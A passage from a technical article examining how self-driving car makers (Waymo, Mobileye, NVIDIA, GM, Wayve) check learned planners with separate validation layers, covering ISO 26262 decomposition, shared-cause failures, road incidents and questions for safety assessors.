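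Mobileye has published the most about its rules, including formulas and a proof for RSS. It claims that a car following RSS will never cause an accident through its driving decisions, which amounts to legal safety under the conditions of that proof. Mobileye's description does not include the limits its cars assume for other road users or how often RSS overrides the planner.

Mobileye also has an arrangement called Primary-Guardian-Fallback, in which a guardian judges the primary system's output and a fallback replaces it if the guardian rejects it. If only the primary fails, the guardian rejects its output and the fallback's output replaces it. If only the guardian fails, the car gets a good output whether the guardian accepts or rejects the primary's. So a dangerous failure involves at least two of the three, as Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation* (2025) reports.

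Wayve, a British company, uses one large network to turn sensor data into motion. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, argues in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that more data alone won't remove the network's errors, and that the architecture has to be functionally safe while remaining end-to-end. An announcement from Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan about Wayve's funding describes the architecture as "safety-by-design", with robotaxi trials with Uber expected from 2026 and consumer cars from 2027. These statements describe an aim, but not a checker that an assessor could examine.

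| Company | What the layer tests | Checker | On rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Every trajectory, against physical limits and traffic law | Separate AI-based system | A "hard backstop", not explained |
| General Motors | Trajectories, against physics, drivable space and safety margins | Analytical guardrails | Not stated |
| NVIDIA | Plans from the end-to-end model | Guardrails and an evaluator that responds to low confidence | Switch to the simpler stack |
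| Mobileye | Distances and right of way under RSS | Published formulas | RSS's proper response |
| Wayve | Not described | Not described | Not described |

None of these descriptions gives an intervention rate, and only Mobileye's refers to a published proof.

### How a checker fits into a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. Topan, Anand and colleagues, in *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, build theirs on four standards:

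- ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, such as a memory fault or a software bug.
- ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but aren't good enough, such as a camera network that doesn't recognise an overturned lorry.
- ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI components, including their training data.
- UL 4600 sets out what the safety case for an autonomous product has to address, without prescribing a design.

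ISO 26262 grades safety requirements from A to D (the strictest), according to how bad the harm could be, how often the situation arises and whether the people involved could control it. QM, the level below A, requires only ordinary quality management. For a driverless car, "do not accelerate into a stationary vehicle" would probably be a D requirement. Nobody has an established way to develop a large neural planner to that grade. Marco Pavone, who leads NVIDIA's research on automated vehicles, describes the difficulty in general terms, saying in a company statement that end-to-end development rules out "traditional compositional design and verification".

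The standard allows a way around this, called decomposition, in which engineers divide a D requirement between two redundant elements, graded C and A, B and B, or D and QM. D and QM is the attractive choice for a learned planner because the checker and the fallback meet the whole D requirement, and the network needs only ordinary quality management. A Wayve job advertisement reposted by Jobera lists decisions on decomposition among a safety engineer's duties, but it doesn't reveal what Wayve decided.

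Decomposition is valid only if the two elements are sufficiently independent. Engineers have to rule out cascading failures, in which a fault in the planner disables the checker, for instance by using up its memory. They also have to rule out common-cause failures, in which a single event disables both. NVIDIA's certified operating system isolates safety-critical functions, which helps against cascading failures but not in situations that both the planner and the checker fail to recognize. Decomposition doesn't change the targets for random hardware failures.

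An AI-based checker such as Waymo's makes the D and QM split harder to justify. If a network in the checker makes the final decision, that network has to meet the D requirement, so the difficulty of meeting it with a learned component moves from the planner to the checker. As with a learned switching rule, engineers could avoid this by letting the learned part only add rejections to those made by a small fixed program. ISO/PAS 8800 would still apply to the learned part's data and training.

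Certificates usually cover something narrower than the checker's decisions:

- TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, certified NVIDIA's DriveOS 6.0 to grade D. This supports the claim that the software runs predictably, but not that the checker rejects the right plans.
- TÜV Rheinland assessed the safety planning and test strategy for NVIDIA's driverless system, and not the results of those tests.
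- TÜV SÜD also recommended Mobileye's safety management system in March 2026, as Mobileye (2026) announced. S&P Global's *TÜV SÜD issues formal recommendation for Mobileye safety management system* adds that the audit was against an EU regulation, 2022/1426. It concerned how Mobileye manages safety work, so it can't settle whether RSS is correctly set up in a particular car.

NVIDIA also runs an inspection laboratory accredited by an American board. The laboratory examines how partners integrate NVIDIA's safety components, so its certificates don't replace an outside assessment of the components themselves.

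The evidence for a safety case can be very hard to collect. One of Topan and colleagues' illustrative targets allows unwarranted emergency braking at high speed once in 10,000 hours. At ten plans a second, that is one false stop in 360 million plans. If every rejection caused an emergency stop, a checker that wrongly rejected one safe plan in a thousand would cause false stops 360,000 times as often as the target allows. A layer that has to reject safe plans this often needs a much milder first response than an emergency stop.

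To show with 95% confidence that a system meets a target failure rate, engineers need about three times the target number of hours without a failure. Topan and colleagues want no more than one fatal failure per 10 million to 100 million hours, so showing this would take at least 30 million failure-free hours. Waymo's 200 million miles come to about 10 million hours if its cars average 20 mph. Even a perfect record over that distance would be too short to show that the cars meet the easier target, and Waymo changed its software along the way.

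Mileage is still good evidence about the whole car. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers have, over more than 100 million miles. That figure is the company's own, and it doesn't show how much the validation layer contributed, because a very good planner with a useless checker could have the same record.

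### When the planner and checker fail together

Mobileye's perception system has a camera-only part and a part that uses radar and lidar. Mobileye calculates the chance that both miss a critical object by multiplying their separate chances, which is correct only if the misses are independent. If each part misses one critical object in 10,000 and the misses are independent, both miss one in 100 million. Engineers could support each part's figure by testing it on about 30,000 critical objects without a miss, whereas testing the combined figure directly would take about 300 million.

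Now suppose some of each part's misses have a cause that always affects both, such as heavy snow. The combined rate gets worse very quickly:

| Share of misses with a common cause | Objects missed by both parts |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 million |
| 0.1% | 1 in 9 million |
| 1% | 1 in 1 million |
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 |
| All | 1 in 10,000 |

Different sensors make independent failures more plausible, but an assessor still has to measure the independence. One way is to collect objects that the cameras missed and count how many the radar and lidar missed too. If there are none among 299 unrelated camera misses, the share of camera misses that all the sensors have in common is below 1% with 95% confidence. That would support a combined miss rate of about one in a million, but not one in 100 million.

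The same arithmetic applies to a planner and its checker. If they share a sensor, a dirty lens affects both. Sharing an encoder, the part of a network that turns raw sensor data into internal features, is usually worse. GM's readable maps and tracks come from the same encoders that supply the planner. If those encoders miss a cyclist, the planner may plan a path through the cyclist and the guardrails may fail to reject it.

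Waymo's architecture raises the same concern. A component called the World Decoder generates the car's trajectories and also produces signals for validating them, and the software in the car has the same structure. Waymo calls the validation layer independent but doesn't describe a separate route from the sensors to it, though one may exist. If the layer relies on the World Decoder's signals, it can catch a bad plan when the network has represented the scene correctly, but probably not one caused by an error in that representation.

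Separate networks can make the same mistakes if engineers train them on the same recordings. If the recordings contain no overturned lorries, both networks may classify one as open road. Faulty labels can also cause shared errors. Topan and colleagues warn that a systematic fault in automatically generated lane labels can bias the whole safety argument. Waymo's cars also use detailed maps, and an outdated map could cause errors in both a planner and a checker that rely on it.

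Training can create a subtler dependence. Agarwal describes rewarding the planner for progress and penalising collisions and boundary violations, all measured using the network's own perception outputs. A planner trained this way learns to propose plans that look safe in those outputs. When the outputs are wrong, it may propose a dangerous plan that looks safe, and a guardrail that uses the same outputs will accept it.

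The evidence that a planner is safe can also be wrong for the same reason the planner is. Waymo's simulator and its Critic, a model for detecting bad driving, come from the same foundation model as the planner. Waymo says the Critic prevents the planner from "grading its own homework". The Critic will catch many errors, because judging a finished drive is easier than planning one, but it may have the same gaps as the planner in what it recognises.

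Such gaps may not show up in an average. Topan and colleagues cite an example from the safety researcher Philip Koopman, in which a car is safer than human drivers overall but most of its accidents involve pedestrians in high-visibility vests. An assessor should therefore ask for results by type of road user, weather and lighting.

### Failures on public roads

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 s before the impact but kept changing its classification of her. The board put the immediate blame on the safety driver, who was looking at a phone. But Uber had programmed a one-second delay before hard braking, to avoid reacting to false alarms. It had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, although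 this separate system could have braked.

A fallback can also do harm when it works as programmed. In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and did not detect that she was under the car, so it tried to pull over, which is often a good fallback, and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they respond after a crash.

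In December 2025, Waymo announced a software recall because its cars had illegally driven past stopped school buses. Waymo says its validation layer checks for compliance with traffic law. The layer may have malfunctioned, but it may instead have had no rule for school buses or received wrong information about them.

### Questions for an assessor

The order of these questions matters because the figures requested later mean little without clear answers to the earlier questions. Waymo's safety layer is the example here.

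1. *What does the layer promise to prevent, and under which assumptions?* The evidence is a written specification with numerical limits, including assured braking, response time and the movements allowed for other road users, and measurements that support each one. Waymo names physical limits, traffic laws and collisions, but gives no values. An assessor should also ask which traffic laws the layer covers.

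2. *What does the car do after a rejection?* A builder should be able to show the fallback for each type of rejection, and to show that the layer confirms the fallback will work before it accepts a plan. Timing logs should cover the slowest cycles as well as the average. "Hard backstop" doesn't answer this question.

3. *Does a fixed rule or a learned model make the final decision?* The decision logic would settle this. If a network can approve a plan that a fixed rule rejects, the assessor should treat the layer as a learned critic, however good its results are. Waymo's description fits either design.

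4. *What do the planner and the checker share?* The builder should trace both from the sensors to the brakes and list every shared sensor, encoder, map, label source, training set, processor and power supply. A test can then remove a pedestrian from the shared features while leaving the pedestrian in the raw sensor data. If Waymo's layer still rejects a plan through the pedestrian, it has a separate way of detecting people. This is probably the most important test for Waymo, given the World Decoder's two roles.

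5. *How many dangerous plans does the layer miss?* The builder can insert known bad plans, run a deliberately poor planner and replay past failures, including the school-bus cases. The assessor should choose some of the tests without telling the builder. Waymo's total mileage can't replace these tests.

6. *How often does the layer intervene, and how often did it need to?* The answer should include the number of interventions per hour, their length and strength, and replays of a random sample with the layer switched off. Waymo has the fleet to measure all of this, so even a short table would tell an assessor far more than the present description.

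7. *Who checked the evidence, and with what tools?* If simulated results matter to the argument, the builder should rerun recorded drives in the simulator with the same software and report where the outcomes differ. Topan and colleagues recommend this check. For Waymo, people or tools outside the foundation model should also review a sample of drives that the Critic passed.

8. *What happens when the planner, the checker or the traffic changes?* The builder should state which tests it repeats after each update and which findings would make it withdraw a version. Waymo requires its safety framework to confirm the "absence of unreasonable risk" before it deploys an improved driver. An assessor would need the thresholds behind that decision, and an example of an update that Waymo held back because of them.
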